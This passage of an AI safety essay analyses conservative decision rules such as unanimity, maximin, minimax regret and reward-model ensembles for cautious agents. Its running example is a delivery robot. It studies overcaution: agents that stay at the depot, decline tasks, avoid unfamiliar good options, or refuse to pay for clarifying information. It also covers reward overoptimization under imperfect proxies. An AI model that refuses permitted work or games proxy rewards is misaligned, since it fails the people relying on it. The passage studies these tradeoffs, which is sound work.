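One commenter expected machine learning researchers to treat conservative concepts as a form of ambiguity detection, which learning theory has defined precisely in several ways. A *hypothesis* is a rule the learner considers possible, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of all such rules. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that fit every training example, so it corresponds to the candidate rewards in earlier sections.

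*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that answers only when every hypothesis consistent with its training examples gives the same answer, and otherwise outputs "don't know". If the hypothesis class contains the true rule and the examples are correct, the true rule is one of those consistent hypotheses, so the system never answers wrongly.

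We can work this out for the numbers from 1 to 30, using the same seven examples and a growing hypothesis class. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers.

| Hypothesis class | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Odd" alone | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Add "odd from 3 to 19" | 9 | 15 | 80% |
| Add "prime from 3 to 19" | 7 | 15 | 73% |
| Add "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" | 4 | 15 | 63% |
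| Every possible rule | 4 | 3 | 23% |

With the first three rules, the system answers "yes" to exactly the primes from 3 to 19, so requiring unanimity produces a conservative concept. If every possible rule is allowed, the system can answer only for the seven numbers it has seen, because for any other number, some rule that fits the examples accepts it and another rejects it.

Khani and colleagues tried the method on questions about American geography, which the system translated into database queries. The training examples didn't show which word matched which part of a query. But from "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", the system could work out "area of Ohio" by adding the second and third and subtracting the first. It could check two translation rules instead of infinitely many, because Khani and colleagues proved that if two rules consistent with the training examples,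 chosen at random in a suitable way, agree on a question, then with probability 1 all the consistent rules do.

After training on 600 questions, the system made no errors on the 280 test questions and produced full queries for 59% of them. The best existing system scored 91.1% on both precision and recall, though Khani and colleagues warn that the figures aren't quite comparable. Someone who chooses the training questions maliciously can make the system answer fewer questions but can't make it answer wrongly. If some of the training answers may be wrong, the system must also keep hypotheses that don't match a few of them, so it answers fewer questions.

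### How coverage shrinks

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that no method guaranteed to avoid errors can answer more cases than a method that answers only when all hypotheses in the version space agree. If a method answers a case where two of these hypotheses disagree, its answer is wrong under one of them, and either could be true because both fit all the evidence.

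They also worked out how much coverage to expect. Suppose the class contains |*F*| hypotheses, the learner sees *m* random examples, and δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. If there are at least as many possible cases as hypotheses, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|*F*| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this guarantees more than 99% coverage for 100 hypotheses, but only about 31% for 10,000 and none for 20,000. In ordinary learning, which tolerates a small share of errors, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

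The formula is close to the best possible. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a worst case in which each hypothesis accepts exactly one thing. A negative example then rules out only one hypothesis, so the system can't answer about things it hasn't seen.

Coverage can be worse with an infinite class of hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses are all the straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side, and every case lies on one of two arcs that bulge toward each other. However many examples the learner has, some consistent line can cut off a sliver of arc between two neighboring examples. Consistent lines therefore disagree about any new case there, and coverage is zero. For other arrangements, such as cases drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, coverage provably grows with more examples.

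The coverage formula depends on new cases resembling the training cases, but the protection against errors does not. So when a concept splits, a unanimous learner answers less often without becoming less accurate, as long as its hypothesis class contains the intended concept.

### Cases unlike the training examples

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, let an adversary choose every case the learner meets. The learner must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. The method succeeds if there is a limit on how many times the learner replies "I don't know". This limit also matters for agents that ask people for help.

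"Knows What It Knows: A Framework for Self-Aware Learning" gives the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. Each time the learner says "I don't know" and then sees what happens, it can rule out at least one pair, so it says this at most 89 times and predicts every other evening correctly. A learner that memorized the outcome for each possible crowd could say it 1,024 times.

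Some simple classes are much harder, such as rules that output "yes" only if certain features are all present. With *n* features, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes. A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" and ask for the answer a number of times that grows like 2^(*n*/2). For 60 features, that is at most 61 mistakes compared with something like a billion requests.

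A learner that accepts a few errors can keep more of its coverage. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow the new cases to come from anywhere, and let the learner look at a batch of them without labels before it decides which to answer. The training cases come from a distribution *P* and the new ones from a distribution *Q*. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

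(share of cases from *P* rejected) + (share of cases from *Q* answered wrongly) ≤ ε

Their algorithm trains a classifier and then looks for another hypothesis that agrees with it on the training cases but disagrees on many cases in the new batch. It rejects the cases where the two disagree and repeats until no such hypothesis is left. The learner therefore abstains only over disagreements that affect a noticeable part of the batch. This lets the guarantee hold for the infinite class of straight lines, where a learner that required strict unanimity could have to abstain on every new case.

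The share of new cases rejected is at most the share of training cases rejected plus the distance between the distributions of training and new cases, which runs from 0 to 1. If the new cases have nothing in common with the old ones, the learner may reject them all. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lowercase handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lowercase and capitals. The simplest version of a variant of their algorithm was accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were capitals. Goldwasser and colleagues intend the method for cases that arrive in batches or that someone can review afterwards. A delivery robot at the edge of a garden has only one case to decide, and a low error rate does not rule out a mistake about that garden.

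All these guarantees depend on the hypothesis class containing the intended rule or a good approximation of it. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv) drops the requirement that some hypothesis is perfect. Its learner matches the best hypothesis in the class by abstaining on a region that shrinks as the data grow, although the exact method is computationally hard. If the class is poor, its best hypothesis may still be wrong about poison.

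*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends standard learning theory from one objective to many proxies, each combining a way of scoring answers, a range of situations and a standard to meet. It studies how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the wider family they come from. The answer depends on how well that family represents what people intended, so the theory still relies on an assumption of representativeness, now about proxies rather than individual examples.

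### Deep networks

Nobody seems to have published an attempt in 2025 or 2026 to build a conservative concept boundary, in Yudkowsky's sense, into a deep network, though some related work may use other names. One reason the theory suggests is that a large network can fit a huge variety of rules. If it answered only when all the parameter settings that fit its training data agreed, it could answer almost nothing, which would put it close to the bottom row of the table.

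The 2,000 reward networks of Mohammedalamen and colleagues are a partial substitute for the full version space. They are a sample from it, and ordinary training makes them agree more often than the full space would. This preserves some coverage but loses the guarantee, because all 2,000 networks can be wrong about the same poison.

An older relative in robotics uses distance from familiar situations. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, trained a network to estimate how good each state is from an expert's demonstrations. The estimate for an unfamiliar state should follow this rule:

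value = (value of the nearest demonstrated state) − λ × (distance to it)

One method slightly altered demonstrated states during training and taught the network to rate the altered states lower. As a result, a robot that strays tends to return to where the expert went. The method did better than plain imitation on three simulated tasks.

The proof assumes that some action can always bring a straying robot closer to the demonstrations, which isn't true of a robot that has fallen off a cliff. It also relies on a suitable measure of distance. For the delivery robot, the edge of a garden may be half a meter from the road while an equally good road is miles away, so a boundary based on physical distance would be in the wrong place. Designers would need a measure that puts gardens far from roads, and they would already have to know much of what "path" means to build one.

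### Searching inside the boundary

Even a well-drawn boundary may include a few bad instances, and a capable agent could find them. An agent looking for the cheapest burrito that fits its concept, or the one it can make fastest, searches the instances inside the boundary more thoroughly than its makers did.

Suppose the concept accepts a burrito if each of 20 measured properties, such as weight and salt content, lies within the range of the five good examples. The accepted region has 2 to the power of 20 corners, more than a million combinations of extreme values, and the examples can occupy at most five of them, so this simple rule is less narrow than it looks. If the cost depends separately on each property and always falls toward one end of its range, the cheapest accepted burrito is at one of the corners, probably one that matches no burrito anyone has ever eaten.

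Yudkowsky hopes that a system can avoid such extremes by staying near the center of the approved examples. That would help, but the center isn't always safe. Suppose some of the approved burritos were kept overnight at 4°C and the others at 70°C. Bacteria grow little at either temperature but thrive at 37°C, halfway between.

Dangerous burritos can harm the user even if they are rare. If one accepted burrito in a million is dangerous, a burrito chosen at random is almost certainly fine. But a search for the cheapest of ten million random burritos has a more than 99.99% chance of including a dangerous one, and it will select that one if whatever makes it dangerous also makes it cheap.

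*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) analyzes a milder kind of pressure, in which the things being classified can change within limits so that the rule accepts them. A false positive does harm if one of them can change into it. The safe choice is nearly always the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples, and learning is only slightly easier than when false positives are forbidden.

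Strict unanimity stays reliable under any amount of search if the intended concept is in the hypothesis class. If it isn't, a strong search is likely to find cases where the hypotheses all agree and are wrong. Detection methods without such guarantees have a poor record. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study of ten proposed ways to detect images designed to fool a classifier, in which the researchers got past all ten. Those researchers were trying to fool the detectors, but a burrito maker that is only searching for a cheap burrito can arrive at the same kind of error.

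Arbital acknowledges that a conservative boundary would have to be free of loopholes under strong optimization, and offers two suggestions. The system could flag unusual instances for a person to check, although the most dangerous instance might be a strange object that convinces people it is a burrito. Or the definition of "conservative" could exclude any instance that is the only accepted one with some special property the search was looking for. But every planned event has at least one special property, which is that the system planned it.

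The MIRI agenda separately covers *mild optimization*, in which systems optimize only as hard as a task requires. A simple version would pick a burrito at random from those the concept accepts. The risk would stay at one in a million, but the burrito would cost about as much as the average accepted one.

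## What does conservatism cost in capability?

The delivery table is enough to calculate how many points the robot gives up on each trip by being cautious. Let *q* be the probability that the designers meant R2, which counts a surface as a path only if the robot has permission to use it. The average scores are then 14 − 34*q* for the garden, 10 − 9*q* for the track and 4 for the road.

The garden has the best average when *q* is below 0.16, the track when *q* is between 0.16 and about 0.67, and the road when *q* is higher. But a maximin agent takes the road whatever *q* is.

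| Probability of R2 | Best choice on average | Its average score | Average loss from taking the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Garden | 13.66 | 9.66 |
| 0.1 | Garden | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | Track | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | Track | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | Road | 4 | 0 |

Maximin therefore gives up the most points on average when the danger is least likely. At *q* = 0.1, the robot gives up 6.6 of the 10.6 points it could expect. In return, it scores 24 points more if R2 is true (4 instead of −20).

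Some companies would accept that loss. With *q* at 0.1, the road has a higher average reward than the garden if the garden's reward under R2 is below −86 instead of −20, and a higher average than the track if the track's reward under R2 is below −50. A company that thinks trespassing is this bad should want the road, but it could also get the road by writing those numbers into the table and maximizing the average.

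Minimax regret is a milder rule and gives up much less. It picks the track, which averages 1.5 points less than the garden and scores 1 if R2 is true. The track therefore provides 21 of the 24 points of protection while giving up 1.5 points a trip. Getting the last 3 points of protection means giving up another 5.1 points a trip.

Caution can also make an agent avoid good things that are unfamiliar, leave tasks undone, improve less in training, or do harm by waiting.

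### Good things avoided and work left undone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. If no training route crossed gold, some of the sampled rewards will make gold bad, just as some make lava bad. Suppose 999 of 1,000 samples score a gold cell at +100 and one scores it at −1. The average is 99.9, but the worst case is −1, so the robot never heads for the gold. More agreement among the 999 would not help, because only evidence against the one negative sample can change the worst case.

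The Lavaland experiment supports the claim that the method avoids lava, but it could not have detected what the robot gave up to do so. It measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The test maps also contained no unfamiliar terrain that was good.

The same problem can arise when a language model generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes an earlier safeguard that keeps the chosen answers close to the model's usual ones, which stopped results from getting worse as the number of answers grew. But the safeguard penalized all unusual answers equally, including some that were better, and it struggled to beat selection without it when the number of answers was well chosen.

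An agent that can decline a task may decline too often. The digit-reading agent of Mohammedalamen and colleagues asked for help with 2% of ordinary digits. It got 0.25 each time instead of at most 1, so its caution lost it at most 0.015 points per digit on average. The question-answering system of Khani and colleagues made no errors but gave full answers to only 59% of its test questions, and coverage shrinks further as a learner considers more rules. The system is still useful if a person can look up the other 41%, but a delivery robot that stayed at the depot on four mornings out of ten probably wouldn't be.

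### Training that stops early

Training on an imperfect proxy often raises the true reward for a while and then lowers it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments on small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 × 14 cells. The paper proposes stopping training before any plausible true reward starts to fall.

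As in Ramachandran and Amir's proof, a reward function is a list of numbers and a policy is a list of visit counts, but here both lists have an entry for each action in each state. The method treats each list as an arrow, and the candidates are all the reward functions whose arrows lie within an angle θ of the proxy's.

Training would raise the proxy reward fastest by moving the policy straight along the proxy's arrow. But no policy can visit the best state all the time, so training soon reaches a limit and has to move along it, gaining less for the same amount of change. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step makes some candidate worse exactly when

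(gain in proxy reward) / (size of the change in the policy) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

The length of the arrow, measured only in directions in which a policy can change, is the gain from a step of size one straight along it. Training stops once a step of that size gains less than sin θ times as much, which means less than 50% as much if θ is 30° and less than 87% if θ is 60°. If the gain per step only falls as training goes on, this stopping point has the best worst case of any point on the training path.

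The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it gave up a lot of true reward. The average loss was about 10% in worlds with random connections between states, 20% in branching trees, 30% in plain grids and 44% in grids with a cliff. Individual runs varied widely. Half the runs in the random worlds lost almost nothing, and some runs in every kind of world gained by stopping early.

Early stopping can lose reward because, as Karwowski and colleagues explain, training almost always stops when only one candidate reward is about to fall and most would still rise. If the true reward is one of those still rising, the agent gives up that improvement unnecessarily. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small, because the candidates were then closer together. In runs where further training would have lowered the true reward, the loss was also smaller when that decline was larger. On the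 line they fitted to these runs, early stopping broke even when it prevented a decline of about a fifth of the full range of reward, although individual runs varied widely around that line.

Someone has to choose θ. If it is too small, the agent may do as badly as it would with no safeguard, and if it is too large, training stops sooner than necessary. The researchers recommend such methods mainly where preventing the decline is essential. They also sketch a version that gets a better estimate of the reward when training would otherwise stop.

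They also derived a worst-case objective for choosing among all policies, not just those on one training path. It splits a policy's list of numbers into a part along the proxy's arrow and a part at right angles to it, and maximizes

(part along the proxy) − tan θ × (part at right angles)

Liu and colleagues' formula for an agent with a reference policy has the same form, with their correlation *r* in place of cos θ. They set *r* to 0.9 for glucose monitoring, so each unit at right angles to the proxy cancels about half a unit along it. For traffic control they set *r* to 0.3, so each unit at right angles cancels more than three. Karwowski and colleagues tested only early stopping, so the losses of 10% to 44% they found may not apply to the worst-case objective.

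### Ensembles of reward models

Early work on language models found a form of caution that reduces capability less. It lowers an answer's score when several reward models disagree about it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. In some tests, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five small models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

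In one set of tests, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the one with the highest combined score was kept. According to the large model, all three rules for combining scores improved the final result over a single small reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, the average eventually led to worse choices as the number of answers per prompt grew, while the two cautious rules did not.

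They also trained the language model directly on the combined scores. Such training usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behavior. With the cautious rules, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably hurting performance. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the model did significantly worse. Steering the model away from answers on which the reward models disagreed therefore reduced performance much less than keeping it close to its original behavior.

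Coste and colleagues warned that taking the lowest score in an ensemble can hurt performance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this method worse overall than using the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* explains such results by the fact that the minimum uses only one score, which is a poor guide when the ensemble is small or its members are alike.

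The choice of zero matters here too. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers can add any constant to its scores for a prompt without changing the ranking. If five models add different constants, the lowest score may just reflect which model added the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by training each model to keep the sum of its two scores for a pair of answers close to zero.

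Ensembles don't remove all the errors, either. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) made better ensembles than models that differed only in their final training. But pretraining several models takes a lot of computing, and the models in these ensembles still shared some errors. Summarization models learned to write summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even ensembles that share their pretraining take extra memory and computing time.

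Subtracting a multiple of the variance can also give a lower score than any of the candidate rewards does. *A Unifying Lens* shows that this rule agrees exactly with its pessimistic formula only when the possible rewards follow a bell curve, and the garden's two scores, 14 and −20, do not. Their average is 10.6 and their variance is 104, so at τ = 1 the rule gives the garden 10.6 − 104/2, or about −41, although the worst candidate gives it −20. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five reward models, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of the variance.

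### Caution that raised scores

In more recent work, caution has sometimes improved true performance. *From Curiosity to Caution* tested its penalty for unfamiliar answers with a small language model that wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The true reward was whether the chosen answer was correct. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (reasoning tasks from other subjects). The penalty came from a network trained only on answers to GSM8K questions.

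| Questions | Reward model alone, best number of answers | Reward model alone, 512 answers | With penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With 512 answers to choose from, adding the penalty helped on all three sets. If the user could have stopped at the best number of answers for the reward model alone, the reward model would have done better than the combination at 512 on the two harder sets, but 1.8 points worse on GSM8K.

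The penalty alone, which in effect chooses the most typical answer, did best on the harder sets. The reward model was unreliable there, so ignoring it did not hurt performance. For one question, adding the penalty to the reward model's score moved a long, incorrect answer in the wrong format from the top of 1,000 answers almost to the bottom. For another, it moved a short, correct answer that followed the instructions from near the bottom to the top. On GSM8K, where the reward model was more useful, combining it with the penalty did slightly better than the penalty alone. A language model whose best answers are unusual would presumably lose more capability from this kind of caution.

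*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) gives an example of how caution can help. An agent chooses among three options and has only noisy estimates of their rewards, with the estimate for the worst option much noisier than the others. An agent that ignored the noise had a 39% chance of ending up with a worse policy than the random choice it started from, compared with 0.15% for an agent that took the noise into account.

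They also prove that the cautious agent is never more likely than the other to fall below its starting point. In the proof, the cautious agent can move no further from that point than the other agent can, so part of the safety may come from changing less. They acknowledge that ignoring the noise can earn more reward when the estimates are accurate. In their tests on language models, reward varied significantly less with the cautious method, but less variation does not imply a higher average.

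### When waiting does harm

Most experiments on cautious agents don't make waiting dangerous. The digit-reading agent, for example, could always get 0.25 by asking for help. In Brown and colleagues' factory, however, doing nothing carried a small risk of a very large penalty, and the most cautious agent replaced parts more often than the one that maximized the average. A cautious rule can therefore lead an agent to act, provided the candidates it considers include the harm from waiting.

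But the choice of zero can hide that harm. Suppose the road and the track are closed and the delivery robot is carrying insulin to a house beyond the garden. In training it carried only ordinary parcels, for which delay didn't matter. Its candidates now differ about delay as well as paths. Some give no penalty for delay, and others subtract 50 points.

| Action | R1, delay harmless | R2, delay harmless | R1, delay costs 50 | R2, delay costs 50 | Worst case |
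|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Garden | 14 | −20 | 14 | −20 | −20 |

Under maximin, the robot goes through the garden. Now suppose the designers give waiting a reward of zero under every candidate reward function, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did when they used the starting state as the reference point.

| Action | R1, delay harmless | R2, delay harmless | R1, delay costs 50 | R2, delay costs 50 | Worst case |
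|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Garden | 14 | −20 | 64 | 30 | −20 |

The robot now waits, even though waiting is much worse than crossing the garden under half the candidate reward functions. Setting the value of waiting to zero makes it safe by definition. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it doesn't need a zero point. The largest regret is 64 for waiting and 20 for crossing the garden, so the robot crosses the garden and delivers the insulin.

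None of these rules helps if every candidate reward on the list treats delay as harmless. A designer who forgets to account for lava could also forget that some parcels are urgent. The robot will then wait, because its worst-case reward for waiting is zero.

### What sets the price

Under maximin, adding a candidate can lower an action's worst case but never raise it. If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rating a good action as bad, the action has a 77% chance of passing five candidates, 36% of passing 20, and less than 1% of passing 100. CVaR is less sensitive to the number of candidates because it averages over a fixed fraction of them, such as the worst tenth. In practice, candidates are rarely independent. Coste and colleagues got better results from four reward models than from three, but a fifth helped little, and none of their ensembles was large enough to show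 good actions being rejected as candidates are added.

The candidate reward function with the lowest rewards can matter more than the number of candidates. The earlier candidate that gives every trip −100 and waiting 0 is enough to keep a maximin robot at the depot, even if its probability is one in a million.

*A Unifying Lens* offers a way to limit this. Its pessimistic formula is equivalent to a game in which an imaginary opponent changes the candidates' probabilities to make an action look as bad as possible. The opponent incurs a penalty of τ times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones. At τ = 10, the one-in-a-million candidate only lowers the track's score from 8.6 to 8.1, and the robot still takes the track. At τ = 1, the penalty is too small to stop the opponent, and the robot stays at the depot.

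How much reward caution gives up also depends on how good the best familiar option is. If the road were worth 9 points instead of 4, maximin would lose 1.6 points a trip at *q* = 0.1 instead of 6.6. If the garden were the only route, the robot would wait and lose the full 10.6. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which adds pessimism to a method for training language models directly on people's preferences, describes a case where one answer has a slightly higher estimated reward than another, but the estimate is much less certain. Choosing the other answer gives up only that slight difference. Language models can usually write many acceptable answers to the same prompt, which is probably one reason caution has reduced their performance so little in these tests.

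Finally, the loss depends on how often the agent meets something new. If only one delivery in a hundred offers an unfamiliar shortcut, the average loss falls from 6.6 points a trip to 0.066. But optimization also leads an agent to unfamiliar cases, because searching through more answers turns up stranger ones. When Coste and colleagues trained a language model on noisy labels, disagreement among the reward models grew to about two and a half times its starting level if the language model was optimized for their average score. With a variance penalty, disagreement rose by only about 20%, so the cautious model met fewer of the cases in which caution lowers performance.

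A delivery robot in a new city may find an unfamiliar shortcut on every route. If it makes 100 trips a day, it gives up an average of 660 points a day until someone tells it what the company meant by "paths".

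## Does a conservative agent want to find out?

The robot can't learn from driving what the company meant. If it crosses the garden, it learns how soft the ground is and how long the trip takes, but those facts are the same under R1 and R2, which differ only in whether the company would approve. A working delivery robot gets no score after each trip, so a thousand trips through the garden would leave the odds at nine to one.

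The missing evidence has to come from people. A gardener might shout at the robot, or a designer might answer a question. Asking usually has a drawback, even if it is only a short delay, so whether the robot stops being cautious depends partly on how much it would give up for an answer.

### What each rule would pay for an answer

The *value of information* is the most reward an agent would give up to learn something before it acts. Suppose a designer will truthfully tell the robot, before the trip, which candidate the company meant. The robot would then take the garden and get 14 points if the answer is R1, or take the road and get 4 if it is R2.

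A robot that maximizes its average score expects 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 = 13.0 points with the answer and 10.6 without it, so it would give up at most 2.4 points to get the answer. A robot that uses minimax regret takes the track when it has no answer, which leaves it with a regret of up to 4 points. The answer would reduce its regret to zero, so it would give up as many as 4 points.

A maximin robot would not give up any points to get the designer's answer. In the worst case, the designer says R2 and the robot takes the road for 4 points, which it would have done without the answer. If getting the answer lowered its score by a hundredth of a point, the worst case would fall to 3.99, so the robot would decline.

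| Rule | Route without the answer | Most the robot would pay | Average gain from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Garden | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Minimax regret | Track | 4 | 3.9 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | Track | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | Road | 0 | 9.0 |
| Maximin | Road | 0 | 9.0 |

The last column shows how much the answer would raise the average score at nine-to-one odds. The robots that keep to the road would gain the most, because they lose the most by waiting, but they are also the ones that would give up no points to get the answer. One answer would serve for every later trip, so at 100 trips a day it would raise the maximin robot's score by 900 points a day on average. The robot would still give up no points for it, because if R2 is right, every trip scores 4 with or without the answer.

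### When the price is zero

For a maximin agent, a free and complete answer is worth

(lowest, over the candidates, of the best available score) − (highest, over the actions, of the worst score)

The first term is the score the agent can guarantee if it learns the right candidate before acting, and the second is the score it can guarantee now. For the delivery robot, the best scores under the candidates are 14 and 4, so the first term is 4. The second term is the road's worst score, which is also 4, so the difference is zero.

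The value is never negative. For any action and any candidate, the action's worst score is no higher than its score under that candidate, which is no higher than the best score under that candidate. Since this holds for every pair, the highest worst score of any action is no higher than the lowest best score under any candidate.

The value of the answer is often exactly zero. Suppose doing nothing scores zero under every candidate and is the best action under one of them. The best score under that candidate is zero, so the first term is at most zero. Doing nothing guarantees a score of zero, so the second term is at least zero. The first term can't be smaller than the second, so both are zero and the answer has no value.

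Both conditions are easy to meet by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met the first by using the starting state as the reference point. The earlier hostile candidate, which gives −100 for every trip and 0 for waiting, meets the second. A maximin robot that stays at the depot because of that candidate won't give up even 0.01 points to ask whether the candidate is right.

Information can still be valuable to a maximin robot. If the robot has found the public staircase, which scores 0 under R1 and 12 under R2, the best score available under the less favorable candidate rises from 4 to 12, while the most it can guarantee without knowing which candidate is correct is still the road's 4. The maximin robot would now sacrifice up to 8 points to find out, compared with 3.2 for the robot that maximizes the average. The information is worthless to it only when, under some candidate, no option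 beats the score it can already guarantee. A longer list is more likely to contain such a candidate, so designers who try to think of every danger can also remove the robot's reason to ask about them.

The formula assumes that the designer's answer is certain. If the designer might be mistaken, the answer makes some candidates less probable but rules none out. A maximin robot ignores probabilities, so it would act as it did before the answer.

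### Good's theorem

An agent that maximizes expected value never has a reason to refuse free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, though Frank Ramsey had written down a precursor decades earlier. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the proof with a table. Each row is an action, each column is a possible answer, and each cell holds the action's average score given that answer. An agent that doesn't learn the answer has to pick one row for every column, while an agent that learns it can pick the best cell in each column. The best cell in a column is at least as good as the cell in any fixed row, so the agent that learns the answer does at least as well on average.

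For the delivery robot, the column maximums are 14 and 4, and their weighted average is 13.0. The best row, the garden, averages 10.6, so the gain from finding out is 2.4. The gain is positive only when some answer would change what the agent does.

The theorem concerns the average before the answer arrives, so the answer itself may be bad news. If the designer says R2, the robot's expected score drops from 10.6 to 4, but without the answer it would have driven through the garden for −20. Information is "free" here only if learning it changes neither the options nor how much their outcomes are worth. In Bradley and Steele's example of evidence that only seems free, a friend offers to name the murderer in *Murder on the Orient Express* before you choose between reading it and going for a walk.

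A maximin agent violates the theorem's main assumption, that the agent maximizes an average. It still has no reason to avoid a free answer, because an answer can only shorten its list of candidate reward functions, and the worst case over a shorter list can't be lower. Agents that mix probabilities with pessimism can have a reason to avoid free answers.

### Paying to stay ignorant

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an influential account of such agents, in which an agent holds a set *C* of probability assignments instead of one. It values an action by the lowest average that any of them gives:

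*V*(action) = min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[score]

This is ordinary expected value if *C* contains a single probability assignment, and maximin if *C* contains every possible assignment. It is CVaR over the worst half of cases if *C* contains every assignment that at most doubles each case's original probability.

Bradley and Steele show how such an agent can pay to avoid evidence. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and a marble is drawn from it. You can bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. However the colors are divided, the chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

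Now suppose someone offers to tell you which urn the coin picked. That urn might contain only black marbles or none, so even after you're told, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges bets by their lowest possible average would then turn this one down and get 0, whichever urn it was. If it foresees this, it would give up as much as 1 point to avoid being told.

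This widening of a definite probability into a range is called *dilation*. Grünwald and Halpern had already argued in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004) that such an agent can be better off ignoring information, even information relevant to what it wants to predict, because this avoids dilation. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld gave further cases in 2008.

The delivery robot can have the same problem with CVaR, even though it has definite odds. Suppose half its customers live next door to the depot, where any route scores 14 under both candidates, and the robot plans for the worst half of all cases. If it picks a route before reading the address, the worst half consists of the distant deliveries, which average 10.6 for the garden and 9.1 for the track, so it picks the garden. If it reads the address first and finds a distant customer, it plans for the worst half of the remaining cases. The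 garden then scores 7.2 and the track 8.2, so it picks the track. Judged before the robot reads the address, reading it lowers the score from 10.6 to 9.1, so the robot would give up as much as 1.5 points to avoid reading it.

Bradley and Steele trace cases like this to violations of the independence axiom, which holds that a preference between two options shouldn't reverse when both are mixed with the same third outcome. Here the third outcome is the customer next door. An agent that ranks all its options but whose preferences reverse in this way will sometimes give up reward to avoid information.

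### Is it irrational to refuse?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, treat refusing information as a reason to reject the whole approach. They write that a statistician who chooses not to look at some of the available data should be embarrassed. They reject the defense that refusing information is a kind of commitment, like a smoker flushing away cigarettes, because a craving is a fact about the smoker's body, whereas people make their own models of uncertainty and can change them on reflection. Their critique does not cover minimax regret.

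Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that a rational agent need not be embarrassed to refuse information. He argues that information still has positive value for these agents, but refusing it also works as a commitment, which is sometimes worth more. An agent that could bind itself to bet on black would lose nothing by hearing which urn it was. Siniscalchi adds that a theorist can fully have only two of three things: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and agents that carry out their earlier plans. In his view, someone who has thought her preferences over and kept them has chosen a different two of the three.

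Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by treating the set of probabilities as a committee. One member, Mrs. Black, is sure that the black marbles are all in urn X. If she were choosing alone, learning the urn would be worth 1.5 to her, since she would bet if it were X and decline if it were Y. But the committee decides whether to bet, and its choices might leave her with as little as −0.5. So the members can all agree to refuse evidence that each would want if choosing alone.

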